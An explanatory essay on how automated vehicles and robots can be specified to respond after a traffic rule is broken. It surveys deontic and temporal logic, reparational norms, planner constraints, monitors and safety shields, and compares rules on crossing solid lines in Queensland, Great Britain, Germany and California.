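# What Autonomous Vehicles and Robots Should Do After a Rule Has Been Broken

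## Rules, violations and what a machine should do next

An automated vehicle is one that software drives for some or all of a journey. Its engineers have to turn traffic law and safety norms into instructions that a program can follow, such as stopping at a line or keeping a distance. Automated vehicles still break rules, because the software errs, another driver causes the breach, or the road leaves no lawful way forward. Deciding what the vehicle should do next is a separate design problem, which also arises for drones, ships and service robots. Logicians, roboticists, machine-learning researchers and lawyers have each worked on parts of it.

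Three situations will serve as examples throughout. In the first, a van has stopped in the lane ahead, and the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle whose behaviour is at issue) can get round it only by crossing a solid line. In the second, a car from the next lane cuts in so closely that the ego vehicle loses its safe gap. In the third, the ego vehicle has hit someone. The blocked lane resembles an example in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), where a vehicle can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line. In the blocked lane, the ego vehicle has not yet broken a rule and must decide whether to. In the cut-in, another driver has already taken the gap away. After the collision, no manoeuvre can undo the breach, but what the vehicle does in the next few seconds still matters a great deal.

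### Obligations, exceptions and violations

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, usually takes obligation as its basic notion and defines the others through it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, an act is permissible when leaving it undone is not obligatory, and forbidden when leaving it undone is obligatory. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not":

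> permitted p = ¬O¬p
>
> forbidden p = O¬p

"Do not cross the solid line" is then an obligation to stay on one's own side of it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a car that are easy to confuse. They are that the car *will* change lanes, perhaps because it hits a slippery patch; that it *can* change lanes; that it *sees to it* that it changes lanes, which makes the change its own doing; and that it *ought* to change lanes. Only the "ought" statement leaves room for a violation, because an obligatory lane change might not happen, whereas whatever is necessary is true.

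When a vehicle does what a rule seems to forbid, someone has to decide whether it broke the rule. Van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, show the difficulty with three housing regulations: there should be no fence around a cottage; if the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence; and if there is a fence, it should be white. If a cottage with a white fence is next to a cliff, the second regulation overrides the ban and the owner has done nothing wrong. Otherwise, the ban stays in force and the owner has violated it; the white paint satisfies only the third regulation, which covers fences that should not be there. By default, they treat the act as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the ban, so that offenders have little chance to pass off an offence as a special case.

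Another example is a person who breaks a promise to prevent a disaster. The duty to prevent the disaster outweighs the duty to keep the promise, but the second duty still applies, unlike the ban on fences, which does not apply next to a cliff.

These distinctions also apply to driving. An ambulance that passes a red light falls under an exception, so the rule does not bind it there. A driver who speeds because of a medical emergency commits a justified violation, because the limit still applies but keeping to it would do more harm. An ordinary driver who runs a red light to save time commits a plain violation. Crossing a solid line to pass the van blocking the lane could be any of these, depending on the local code and why the van is there. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a formal system with a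 base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. Where the law contains such an exception, a careful crossing is not a violation. Where it does not, the crossing needs a justification, and the vehicle may have obligations afterwards.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, built this kind of sorting into a simulation of two road junctions, using rules from the UK Highway Code. A monitor, standing in for a traffic camera, records potential violations from visible facts alone (the light is red, the vehicle is moving). A second program, the validator, then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter. If they did, the violation is classed as "mitigated", and otherwise as punishable. The ambulance and the ordinary car therefore produce the same camera record, but only the car's violation is punishable.

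Because of this split, the camera does no legal reasoning. But the validator tests only for permission, so in the terms used here it detects exceptions but not justifications. Sartor and colleagues mention a speeding driver who escapes a penalty because of a medical emergency. Under their two definitions, that driver's violation would be punishable unless someone had already written the emergency into the rules as a permission.

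### Norms for after the breach

A reparational norm applies only once someone has broken another rule, the primary rule. Logicians call it a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has everyday cases: you should not hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise; you should return library books on time, but if you do not, you must pay a fine. People do neglect their duties, and it still matters what they do next. The form is:

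> A is required.
>
> If A fails, B is required.

For the cut-in, A is a safe gap and B is restoring it. For a hospital robot in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), A is a full medicine cabinet and B is placing an order. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017), a paper on a mark-up language for legal rules, describes longer ordered lists in which each duty applies once all the earlier ones have been violated.

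The second line of the form needs care. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that where B compensates for a breach, its trigger should be the violation of A, which is more than the bare fact that A is false. Suppose a vehicle that is across the solid line must return at once and log an offence. If the trigger is simply "the vehicle is across the line", the duty also falls on a vehicle that crossed under an exception. The trigger has to include the obligation that the vehicle broke:

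> (O A and ¬A) → O B

Doing B does not make the original act permitted, either. Governatori calls a compensated violation "weakly compliant", meaning it is still legal but less ideal than no violation. His example is an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal data without a court order but accepts destroying the data unread as compensation. The act also lets an organisation collect medical data only if it has permission to collect personal data. An organisation that collects both kinds without an order and then destroys the personal data has compensated for that breach, but it is still in breach over the medical data because it never had permission to collect personal data. Similarly, if a vehicle crosses a line unlawfully and hurries back, the quick return does not entitle it to any privilege that another rule grants to vehicles with permission to cross.

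### Whose violation it is

Sometimes one party breaks a rule and another must respond. In the cut-in, one driver's manoeuvre creates a duty for the ego vehicle. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds the same structure in legislation. If a notified body (an organisation officially tasked with assessing AI systems) fails in its obligations, the authority that supervises it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. A vehicle can also prepare for other people's violations. Manas and colleagues describe a system that measures how closely an observed car satisfies formal traffic rules and uses a neural network to predict whether it will soon break one.

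Some breaches have no author. Traffic bunches up, and a gap closes although everyone drove reasonably. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) takes the rule that a car must not hit another from behind and considers a car that, through no fault of its own, reaches a point where every possible future contains the collision. The obvious formal version of the rule now demands the impossible, and nobody can design a controller to meet it. The proposed repair changes what the car has to ensure:

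> before: the car ought to ensure that it does not hit anyone from behind
>
> after: the car ought to ensure that it does not *deliberately* bring about such a hit

In the technical sense used here, an agent brings about an outcome "deliberately" only if its action guarantees that outcome and at least one future open to it lacked the outcome. When every future open to the agent contains the collision, the second condition fails and the duty lapses as a matter of logic.

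That is fair to the car, but if the duty has lapsed, there is no violation, and a reparational norm that applies only after a violation never takes effect. The collision itself must therefore trigger the duties to stop and help, whoever was at fault.

### Always, eventually, until

What a vehicle owes after a breach depends on the order of events and on time, so researchers often write road rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of moments. Three of its operators do most of the work:

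- "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later moment.
- "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment.
- "p until q" means that q holds at some moment, now or later, and p holds at every moment before it.

Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give a version of rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, under which a driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. With the abbreviations spelled out it reads:

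> there is a stop sign at the junction → always (the vehicle stops until (there is a safe gap and (there is a safe gap until the vehicle enters)))

The formula requires the vehicle to stay put until a gap opens, and the gap has to last until the vehicle enters the junction. Once a vehicle has rolled past the sign, the formula is false, and it doesn't specify what to do next.

"Until", as defined above, requires the awaited event to happen eventually. One of the driving rules in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) requires a car that wants to turn right, where a sign forbids turning on red, to stop until the light is green. If the signal is broken and never turns green, a car that waits forever makes the formula false even though it has done nothing wrong. With a weaker operator, "weak until", the car would satisfy the rule by staying stopped, even if the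 light never turned green.

Governatori also separates duties to maintain something from duties to achieve it. Staying on one's own side of the line is a duty to maintain, and "always" suits it. Getting back after a crossing is a duty to achieve, which calls for "eventually", but "eventually" sets no date. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it for German motorways, and their rule on safe distance covers the cut-in. Slightly simplified:

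> always ((the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not begin a cut-in within the last t_c seconds) → the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance)

Here t_c is the time the ego vehicle has to recover the gap. The grace period is in the "if" part of the rule, where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also puts exceptions. So for t_c seconds after a cut-in, the ego vehicle is not violating the rule, and this formula does not require it to do anything. The full duty then applies again immediately. There is no grace period if the gap closes for any reason other than a cut-in.

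### Where a rule sits in a driving system

A traffic rule can be built into a driving system at several points, and the choice affects what happens when the vehicle cannot follow the rule. The planner, which works out the vehicle's path and speed, can treat a rule such as a minimum following distance as a hard constraint and discard every plan that breaks it. If the ban on crossing a solid line is a hard constraint, the vehicle will wait behind a van blocking its lane for as long as the van stays. If the rule is instead a cost term, breaking it adds a penalty that the planner weighs against delay or danger. A monitor checks the plan or the vehicle's motion against the rule but does no planning itself. Manas and colleagues describe some monitors that reject plans and others that trigger emergency braking.

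Designers can also apply the rule during training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards, which designers can set so that duties follow from them. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a high reward at a checkpoint gives the agent a duty to reach it with probability at least 0.7. The researchers then forced the agent off course towards a playground and verified that it had a new duty there, to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 so that it could try again.

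In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) put the rules in a separate program that the car consults. The car sends the program a context ("standard" or "emergency"), a list of beliefs (such as "the light is red") and a list of intentions (such as "approaching a traffic light"). A rule applies if its context matches and every belief and intention it names is on the car's lists. The program collects the actions from all the rules that apply and labels each one "must", for a legal requirement, or "should", for advice. The researchers went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand, left out those that make no sense for an autonomous car (one concerns tinted glasses), split others into parts, and ended with 313 rules in code.

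When a car has driven out of fog with its fog lights still on, the adviser returns the rule that it must switch them off, along with general duties to drive carefully and considerately. Switching them off repairs a small breach. The car may still not follow the advice, and Collenette and colleagues found that this matters when they compared simulated drivers. One driver followed all the advice. Another, named "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" items. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

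Because the adviser is separate from the car's own software, it can also act as a monitor and report breaches to an outside body without the manufacturer disclosing its code. This works only if the car describes its situation accurately. The adviser does not check whether the actions it returns conflict, so the car has to resolve any conflict itself. Each answer also depends only on the current query, so a car that left the fog ten seconds ago and one that has dazzled other drivers for an hour can send the same beliefs and get the same advice. A reparational norm that depends on earlier events will work only if the car includes its past breaches among its beliefs.

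### Six questions for a specification

The author of a rule must specify more than what it forbids. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) lists the parts of a norm, drawn from earlier work: the conditions that switch it on and off, the condition for fulfilling or violating it, a deadline, a repair and a punishment. In its example of litter on a plaza, dropping rubbish is the violation and picking it up is the repair. The violation also switches on a second norm, which imposes a fine if the litter is not picked up in time. The paper's logic records the time of each violation, so it can represent an agent breaking the same norm twice, which older systems with a single "in violation" mark could not do.

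A vehicle needs two additions to that list, because a repair on the road can break further rules and because other people may have to learn of the breach. A specification for behaviour after a violation then has six questions to answer:

1. Is it a violation? Crossing the line to pass the van may fall under an exception.
2. What is now required? After the cut-in it is more distance; after the collision, stopping and helping.
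3. By when? "Eventually" is no use to the driver behind.
4. At what cost to other rules? Hard braking restores the gap in front and may endanger the car at the back.
5. Who must be told? It could be the passengers, the operator, the police or nobody.
6. When does the duty end? A restored gap settles the cut-in, but coming to a halt does not settle a collision.

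## Why rules written only as prohibitions stop guiding after a violation

Engineers often encode road rules as prohibitions, such as never crossing the solid line, never exceeding 50 km/h, and never letting the gap shrink below a safe distance. A prohibition divides behaviour into allowed and forbidden, which is enough to guide a vehicle while it still has an allowed option. Once the vehicle has broken a rule, or can't avoid breaking one, it also needs a ranking of the forbidden options. For example, crossing the line and returning immediately is better than continuing towards oncoming traffic. Common encodings of prohibitions provide no such ranking, or only a very coarse one, for reasons that differ between encodings.

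### A planner with no plan left

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, work with a planner that chooses steering and braking to minimise a cost. For ordinary driving, the cost adds up two things over the next few moments, how far the car strays from its intended path and how sharply it changes its steering:

> J = C₁ · Σ (distance from path)² + C₂ · Σ |change in steering angle|

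The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each matters. Hard constraints stand outside this sum.

In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation, a car on a two-lane road with a right shoulder approaches an obstacle blocking its lane. It can brake, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. When both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car brakes to a stop and stays there. It has broken no rule, but it has no way to continue, and Gerdes and Thornton point out that the car and the obstacle now form a bigger obstacle for everyone behind.

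The outcome is worse if the car cannot stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so if something falls off a lorry 10 metres ahead, no plan avoids both hitting it and leaving the lane. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. The solver returns no solution and does not distinguish a brief swerve over an empty shoulder from a full-speed impact, because each breaks a hard constraint. Each further hard constraint makes infeasibility more likely.

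The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds while the problem has a solution. When there is none, the solver replaces the constraint with a very large penalty and looks for the least bad plan. By giving different constraints different penalties, a designer can make the car cross a line rather than hit a cyclist. This helps the car that cannot stop, but not the car waiting behind the obstacle, because waiting is a feasible plan. To get that car moving, Gerdes and Thornton have to lower the penalty for crossing the boundary until the goal of making progress outweighs it. They do this on the left where the road is a passing zone, and otherwise consider the shoulder, perhaps only after the car has stopped. They suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and most traffic laws as penalties. Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*,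 shows how such design choices change the car's behavior in experiments with a real automated vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

### A monitor that cannot leave its violation state

To check a temporal-logic rule while a vehicle is moving, engineers usually translate it into an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each new observation. "Never cross the line" belongs to a class that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call safety specifications. If a run violates such a specification, some finite opening stretch of the run already settles the matter, and nothing that happens later can make the run satisfy it. Here that stretch ends at the first crossing, and the monitor needs only two states:

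| Current state | Next state if the car is in its lane | Next state if the car is across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

In the bottom row, a violation is permanent, so a car that returns after two seconds gets the same verdict as one that drives a kilometre on the wrong side. The verdict correctly records whether the car ever crossed, which may be all an auditor wants to know. But after the crossing, the monitor gives every continuation the same score, so a planner cannot use it to choose between them.

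Training can run into the same problem. Many methods train a policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions, to maximise the probability that the whole run satisfies the formula. After one crossing, that probability is zero whatever the vehicle does, so the objective no longer favours any action over another. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) build automata that detect violations. These also get stuck, so they reset each automaton after a violation to ensure that punishment stops once the agent has put things right and that the next violation is still detected.

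### Why adding a second rule does not help

An obvious response is to keep the ban and add a reparational norm. Let p stand for "the car is across the line" and q for "the car is back in its lane within three seconds":

> Rule 1: always ¬p
>
> Rule 2: always (p → q)

In ordinary temporal logic, the second rule adds nothing, and the derivation is short. Take any run that satisfies Rule 1. At every moment of that run, p is false. In classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so p → q is true at every moment, and the run satisfies Rule 2 as well. The runs that satisfy both rules are therefore exactly the runs that satisfy the first:

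> (always ¬p) ∧ always (p → q) ≡ always ¬p

The equivalence holds whatever q is, even if q is "the car accelerates towards oncoming traffic". Once the car has crossed, the combined formula is false whether or not the car returns.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example with two rules. A car must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to open up more space in front. The second rule applies only when the first is already broken. If a tailgater closes to 8 metres, the two rules taken together are therefore broken, even if the car slows down as the second requires.

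Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for obligations in general. They also consider a looser standard, "weak compliance", under which a run passes if the agent makes up for every duty it breaks by fulfilling the matching reparational norm. They prove that under this standard, removing the primary rule leaves the specification unchanged, as long as no other norm depends on that rule and the reparational norm has no further repair of its own. Crossing and returning is then considered just as good as never crossing.

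Both results appear in a small computer game. A merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to a market, and in some places bandits attack. The merchant must stay out of dangerous places, but if it is in one, it must negotiate, which means handing over its goods. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous place. Under full compliance, the specification reduces to "never be in danger", and the merchant cannot leave the area around its home. Under weak compliance, the most profitable permitted route goes through two dangerous places, even though a safer path avoids the second.

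The merchant has to enter danger once, but it should give up its goods there and then take the safer path. Neufeld and colleagues got this behaviour from a separate program, a "normative supervisor", which uses a logic of duties to filter the merchant's actions at each step and picks a lesser evil when no action complies. They worked out the two temporal-logic routes by hand because the tool for enforcing the formulas was still in development, but the routes follow directly from the formulas.

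### How far Governatori's argument reaches

Governatori draws a broader conclusion from problems of this kind, namely that temporal logic may be unsuitable for representing norms at all. Part of his case concerns the trigger of a reparational norm, a duty together with its breach (O A and ¬A). If "obligatory" simply means "always", this becomes:

> (always A) ∧ ¬A

"Always" includes the present moment, so this condition can never be true, and a norm that depends on it will never apply. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) reports another form of the objection, in which an agent that has broken its duty could derive that it may do anything, because anything follows from a contradiction.

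Governatori then tries a better encoding. He defines a new operator that is satisfied if the primary rule holds throughout, or if it fails at some moment and the compensation happens then or later. He writes "permitted" as "eventually happens", because "permitted" is the counterpart of "obligatory" in deontic logic, just as "eventually" is the counterpart of "always" in temporal logic.

He then applies these formulas to his invented privacy act, again using the organisation that collects personal and medical data without a court order and then destroys the personal data. The organisation satisfies every formula, but the dozen or so legal professionals he consulted, including high court judges and law professors, all said that collecting the medical data was illegal. The formulas go wrong because they turn the ban on medical data into "if the organisation never collects personal data, it never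 collects medical data". Collecting personal data broke one ban and made the "if" part false, so the second ban no longer applied. A road rule written in the same way, such as "if the car never crosses the line, it never overtakes here", would allow any car that crosses the line to overtake.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. A permission to do something is quite different from a prediction that it will happen. They leave out any symbol for "permitted" and write three formulas that sort the possible runs directly. Adapted to the solid line, with p for an unexcused crossing and r for the return, they are:

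> compliant: always ¬p
>
> repaired: (eventually p) ∧ always (p → eventually r)
>
> violating: eventually (p ∧ ¬ eventually r)

Every run falls under exactly one of these categories, and the organisation in the privacy example is classified as violating, as the lawyers said it should be.

So Governatori's argument rules out equating "obligatory" with "always" and "permitted" with "eventually". He concedes that it shows only one formalisation to be unsuitable. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni later proved a stronger result about translations of this type. No temporal formula can behave as an obligation does in deontic logic. Suppose a temporal formula stood for an obligation and was true on exactly the runs that comply with it. Its negation would then mean "this is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so on a compliant run the formula and its negation would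 both be true, which is impossible. The proof does not apply to the approach of Alechina and colleagues, since their formulas only describe runs.

The three formulas for sorting runs do not rank a repaired run above a violating one, so the designer has to add that ranking before a planner can use them. Governatori also objects that a person must already have done the legal reasoning to know which runs belong in which class. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni automate part of that work. Their program uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of facts breaks a duty, then compiles the bad combinations into a temporal formula. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, but the program has to run only once, before training. When the norms include a reparational one, however, the program returns the formula for full compliance, so the merchant cannot leave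 home.

Standard deontic logic, the basic modal logic of obligation, has a similar weakness. In that logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. Since "if p then q" follows from "not p", a ban on crossing yields a conditional duty for every q:

> O¬p → O(p → q)

It ought to be that if the car crosses, it returns, and it also ought to be that if the car crosses, it stays across. A designer can put the "if" outside the obligation and write p → Oq, but that is trivially true of every car that stays in its lane, again for any q. Governatori reports that his privacy paradox also arises in this logic. He suspects that the problem affects any logic that counts an act as permitted when it occurs in at least one legally acceptable state, because a compensated violation is such a state.

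### Scoring only the worst moment

Numbers can replace the yes-or-no verdict, but this helps only if they respond to what the vehicle does after the breach. A common choice in temporal logic is the robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks a formula. For "always at or below 50 km/h", it is the smallest margin that occurs at any moment of the run:

> score = minimum over time of (50 − speed)

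Suppose two cars reach 60 km/h. Car A slows steadily and is back at 50 km/h after two seconds. Car B slows to 59 km/h and holds that speed for half a minute.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Afterwards | back at 50 in 2 s | holds 59 for 30 s |
| Worst-moment score | −10 | −10 |
| Summed excess | ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 km/h-seconds | about 9 × 30 = 270 km/h-seconds |

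Car A and Car B exceed the limit by the same amount at their worst moment, so a score based on that moment is the same for both. Adding up the excess speed over time gives Car B a total 27 times as large as Car A's. This total is the extra distance a car has covered compared with one driving at the limit, which is about 3 metres for Car A and 75 for Car B.

The score still gives some guidance, since accelerating to 70 would lower it to −20, but slowing down from 60 would not raise it. Restarting the calculation at each planning step does not help as long as it includes the present moment, which is the worst moment in every plan that brakes or holds speed.

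Sometimes the worst moment matters most. When a car passes a pedestrian, for example, the closest approach may be more informative than the average distance. A sum can also mislead. Driving 1 km/h over the limit for four and a half minutes also comes to 270 km/h-seconds, but few people would think it as bad as what Car B did. Designing better violation scores is a question for planning, but any useful score for a rule about speed or following distance has to keep changing while the breach continues.

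### Shields outside their safe set

A shield is a program that stands between a learning system and the vehicle and lets through only safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the rules and a coarse model of the surroundings. They treat driving as a game in which the environment moves, the vehicle responds, and the vehicle loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield keeps the vehicle within the "winning region", the set of states from which it can avoid losing whatever the environment does. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield also rules out the states from which the car could no longer stop.

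Shields are useful because of this foresight, but it works only inside the region. Outside the region, by definition, no strategy guarantees safety, so a shield that lists only safe actions has an empty list. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a shield as a function that gives each action a 1 if it is safe and a 0 if it is not. The program multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that number, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. If every action gets a 0, the total is zero and the division is impossible. The definition therefore has to include a separate default policy for such states, and the shield doesn't specify what that policy should do.

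Other designs still give guidance when a violation is likely, but not after it has occurred. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if it raises the probability of a violation too far above the lowest achievable level, and it can fall back on the safest action when no action is good enough. Once the violation has occurred, its probability is 1 for every action, so no action is safer than another by this measure.

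Even a carefully certified shield will not keep a vehicle inside its safe set forever. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) assumes that a system in the set that takes an approved action will still be there at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is one in a thousand and the system makes ten decisions a second, the guaranteed probability that it has stayed inside throughout falls to about 37% in under two minutes. The true probability may be much higher, but the assumption covers only systems that are inside the set. A car that another driver has just cut in on may well be outside, and it needs a recovery controller designed to bring it back.

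### When prohibitions are enough

Prohibitions still have advantages. They are short, and an auditor can check a recorded drive against "never above 50 km/h" without deciding what the driver should have done instead. They also support strong guarantees. Alshiekh and colleagues can guarantee that a shielded system obeys its rules during and after training, however slowly it learns and however it works internally, provided that their model of the surroundings is sound. Gerdes and Thornton observe that in the vast majority of situations, a car can drive smoothly, obey every traffic law and avoid collisions at the same time. A reparational norm would not be needed in those situations.

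A prohibition is adequate as long as the vehicle always has a way to comply and always takes it. This requires that the vehicle start in a state from which it can keep complying, that its rules not conflict, that its sensors and brakes work, and that the designer's model include everything other people might do. These conditions are realistic for a robot in a fenced-off warehouse aisle, or for a rule that depends only on the vehicle itself, such as a speed limit that the car knows well in advance.

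A shield, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation, can guarantee a safe following distance only while the vehicle is in the winning region, the set of states from which it can always avoid a violation. This condition is hard to meet in traffic. If the shield's model allows neighbouring cars to cut in at any moment, the winning region may not include any position beside another car, and the shield will keep the vehicle out of ordinary traffic. If the model excludes cut-ins, the vehicle can drive, but the guarantee lapses the first time a car cuts in. After a collision, the vehicle has already left the winning region, so the guarantee no longer applies.

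The blocked lane is a different case because the car can still comply by waiting. The prohibition gives clear guidance, and the dispute is over whether anyone wants the car to follow it.

### What a repaired encoding needs

The merchant's second route shows why a designer should not simply replace the ban with a duty to make amends. The ban has to stay in force, and it and the reparational norm each need their own penalty. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler similarly note that a method built on a single temporal-logic specification cannot handle reparational norms. With separate penalties, a car that has crossed the line has already incurred the penalty for crossing but can still avoid the other by returning.

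The vehicle needs a stored record that it crossed the line and that no exception applied in order to trigger the reparational norm. The penalty has to keep growing while the car remains across the line, so that returning sooner always reduces the total. The designer has to define an action for every state the vehicle can reach, including states outside the safe set. The monitor must also be able to register a second crossing after the first.

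Two comparisons in simulation will expose most of the failures described here. The first starts with the car across the line and compares how the encoding scores returning and staying there. "Always ¬p" fails this test because it scores both the same. The second test, which weak compliance fails, starts with the car in its lane and a clear road ahead, and compares staying in the lane with crossing briefly before coming back.

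## Deciding when crossing a solid line is permitted

When a van blocks an autonomous vehicle's lane beside a solid centre line, the local traffic code determines whether the vehicle may go round it. Some codes contain an exception for obstructions. Under others, a driver who crosses can only raise a general defence of necessity or rely on the police not to enforce the rule. A developer who gets this wrong will either leave cars waiting when they could legally pass or make them break the law whenever a stopped van blocks the lane.

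### What four traffic codes allow

Section 139 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009) lets any driver cross a dividing line to avoid an obstruction. One aim of the regulation is to keep Queensland's rules substantially uniform with those in the rest of Australia. According to the NRMA, a motoring organisation in New South Wales, drivers in that state must have a clear view of oncoming traffic, and crossing must be safe, necessary and reasonable in all the circumstances. A fallen tree, a crashed vehicle or a broken-down car counts as an obstruction, but a slow vehicle or one that has stopped in a line of traffic does not. These examples don't cover a delivery van whose driver has gone into a shop.

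In Great Britain, that van is an easy case. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, which the bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road* reprints, covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. If it is necessary and the road is clear, a driver may cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. Drivers may also cross to enter a side road or adjoining premises. The rule does not cover the fallen tree, because it is not a vehicle. The regulations behind the code, the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, do cover it, because they also allow a driver to cross to avoid an accident or because of circumstances outside the driver's control, two exceptions that a programmer working only from the Highway Code would miss.

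Rule 130 of the Highway Code, by contrast, bans drivers from areas of chevrons with solid borders "except in an emergency" and doesn't list specific exceptions. Software can check whether a bicycle is doing less than 10 mph much more easily than it can recognise an emergency.

German law has no exception for obstacles. The road traffic regulations (StVO), as published on the justice ministry's law portal, Gesetze im Internet, forbid drivers to cross the continuous line defined under sign 295 even partly. The exceptions in that entry cover other situations. A vehicle too large to get round a roundabout otherwise may drive over the edge of the central island if this endangers nobody. Drivers may also cross a line at the edge of the carriageway to reach a property entrance they cannot otherwise reach. A separate entry, for sign 296, covers a solid line with a broken one beside it and lets drivers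 on the broken side cross if they do not endanger traffic. Since the drafters wrote these exceptions out in detail, it is hard to infer an unwritten one for stopped vans under sign 295.

German law deals with the blocked lane by restricting parking rather than by letting drivers cross the line. Nobody may park where less than 3 metres of lane would remain between the parked vehicle and the line. A car can pass a legally parked van without touching the line, so when a parked van blocks the lane, its driver has often committed the first violation. The parking rule does not cover a van that has broken down, because that van is not parked. The formal system that Manas and colleagues describe makes an exception for passing a stalled vehicle, so it would misstate the German rule.

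California also has no exception for a stopped van. Section 21460 of the Vehicle Code forbids driving to the left of double solid yellow lines, except to turn left at an intersection, driveway or private road, or to make a lawful U-turn. Under the state's driver handbook, drivers may also cross where signs direct them to because their side of the road is closed or blocked. This covers roadworks, but not a van that has just stopped.

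| | Who may cross to get past an obstacle | Which obstacle | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Any driver | An obstruction, but not slow or queuing traffic | Clear view, necessary and reasonable, safe |
| Great Britain | Any driver | A stationary vehicle, or a bicycle, horse or maintenance vehicle at up to 10 mph | Necessary, road clear |
| Germany | Nobody under sign 295; ambulances have a separate exemption | None | Only necessity or official discretion remains |
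| California | Drivers whom signs direct across | A closed or blocked side of the road | Otherwise only necessity or tolerance remains |

### Necessity and tolerance

Where the traffic code has no exception, a driver may still have a defence in general law. Under section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences, a person who breaks a rule to avert a present danger does not act unlawfully if there was no other way to avert it, the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed, and the act was an appropriate means. Dutch law has a comparable principle, which can cover a driver who carefully passes a red light to get an injured person to hospital. These defences combine three tests:

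- Necessity: would keeping the rule cause real harm?
- Proportionality: is the breach as small as it can be, and is the harm it avoids greater than the harm it risks?
- No lawful alternative: could the driver have waited, reversed or taken another road?

If a load falls off a lorry ahead and the opposite lane is empty, a short swerve across the line passes all three tests. Crossing the line to get round a delivery van because the passengers are late fails, since a delay is not a danger and waiting is lawful. The difficult cases lie between these two. For example, a car waiting behind a van just after a blind bend may be in real danger of being hit from behind, and the danger grows as the queue lengthens. None of the four codes sets a time after which waiting stops being a reasonable alternative, so the developer has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

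A Dutch case shows how courts can treat a driver who leaves the lane in an emergency. A roe deer ran out of a forest at night, and the driver swerved into the left lane and hit another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself. Dutch courts are otherwise strict. They seldom accept that a car's collision with a pedestrian or cyclist was beyond the driver's control, and they expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes.

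Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built the three tests into simulated pedestrians controlled by language models in a small tile-based town. Before an agent may break a rule, the model scores the legitimacy of doing so from 1 to 100, and the agent must comply if the score is below its threshold. In one scenario, a café caught fire and the way out led through a red light. Agents running on GPT-4o chose to break the rule at 81% of their decision points and broke unrelated rules at only 2%. They went back to obeying signals about four time steps after leaving the fire area. Agents with an older design that lacked the tests mostly carried on as normal or queued at the light. They chose to break the rule only 12% of the time but broke unrelated rules far more often (31%).

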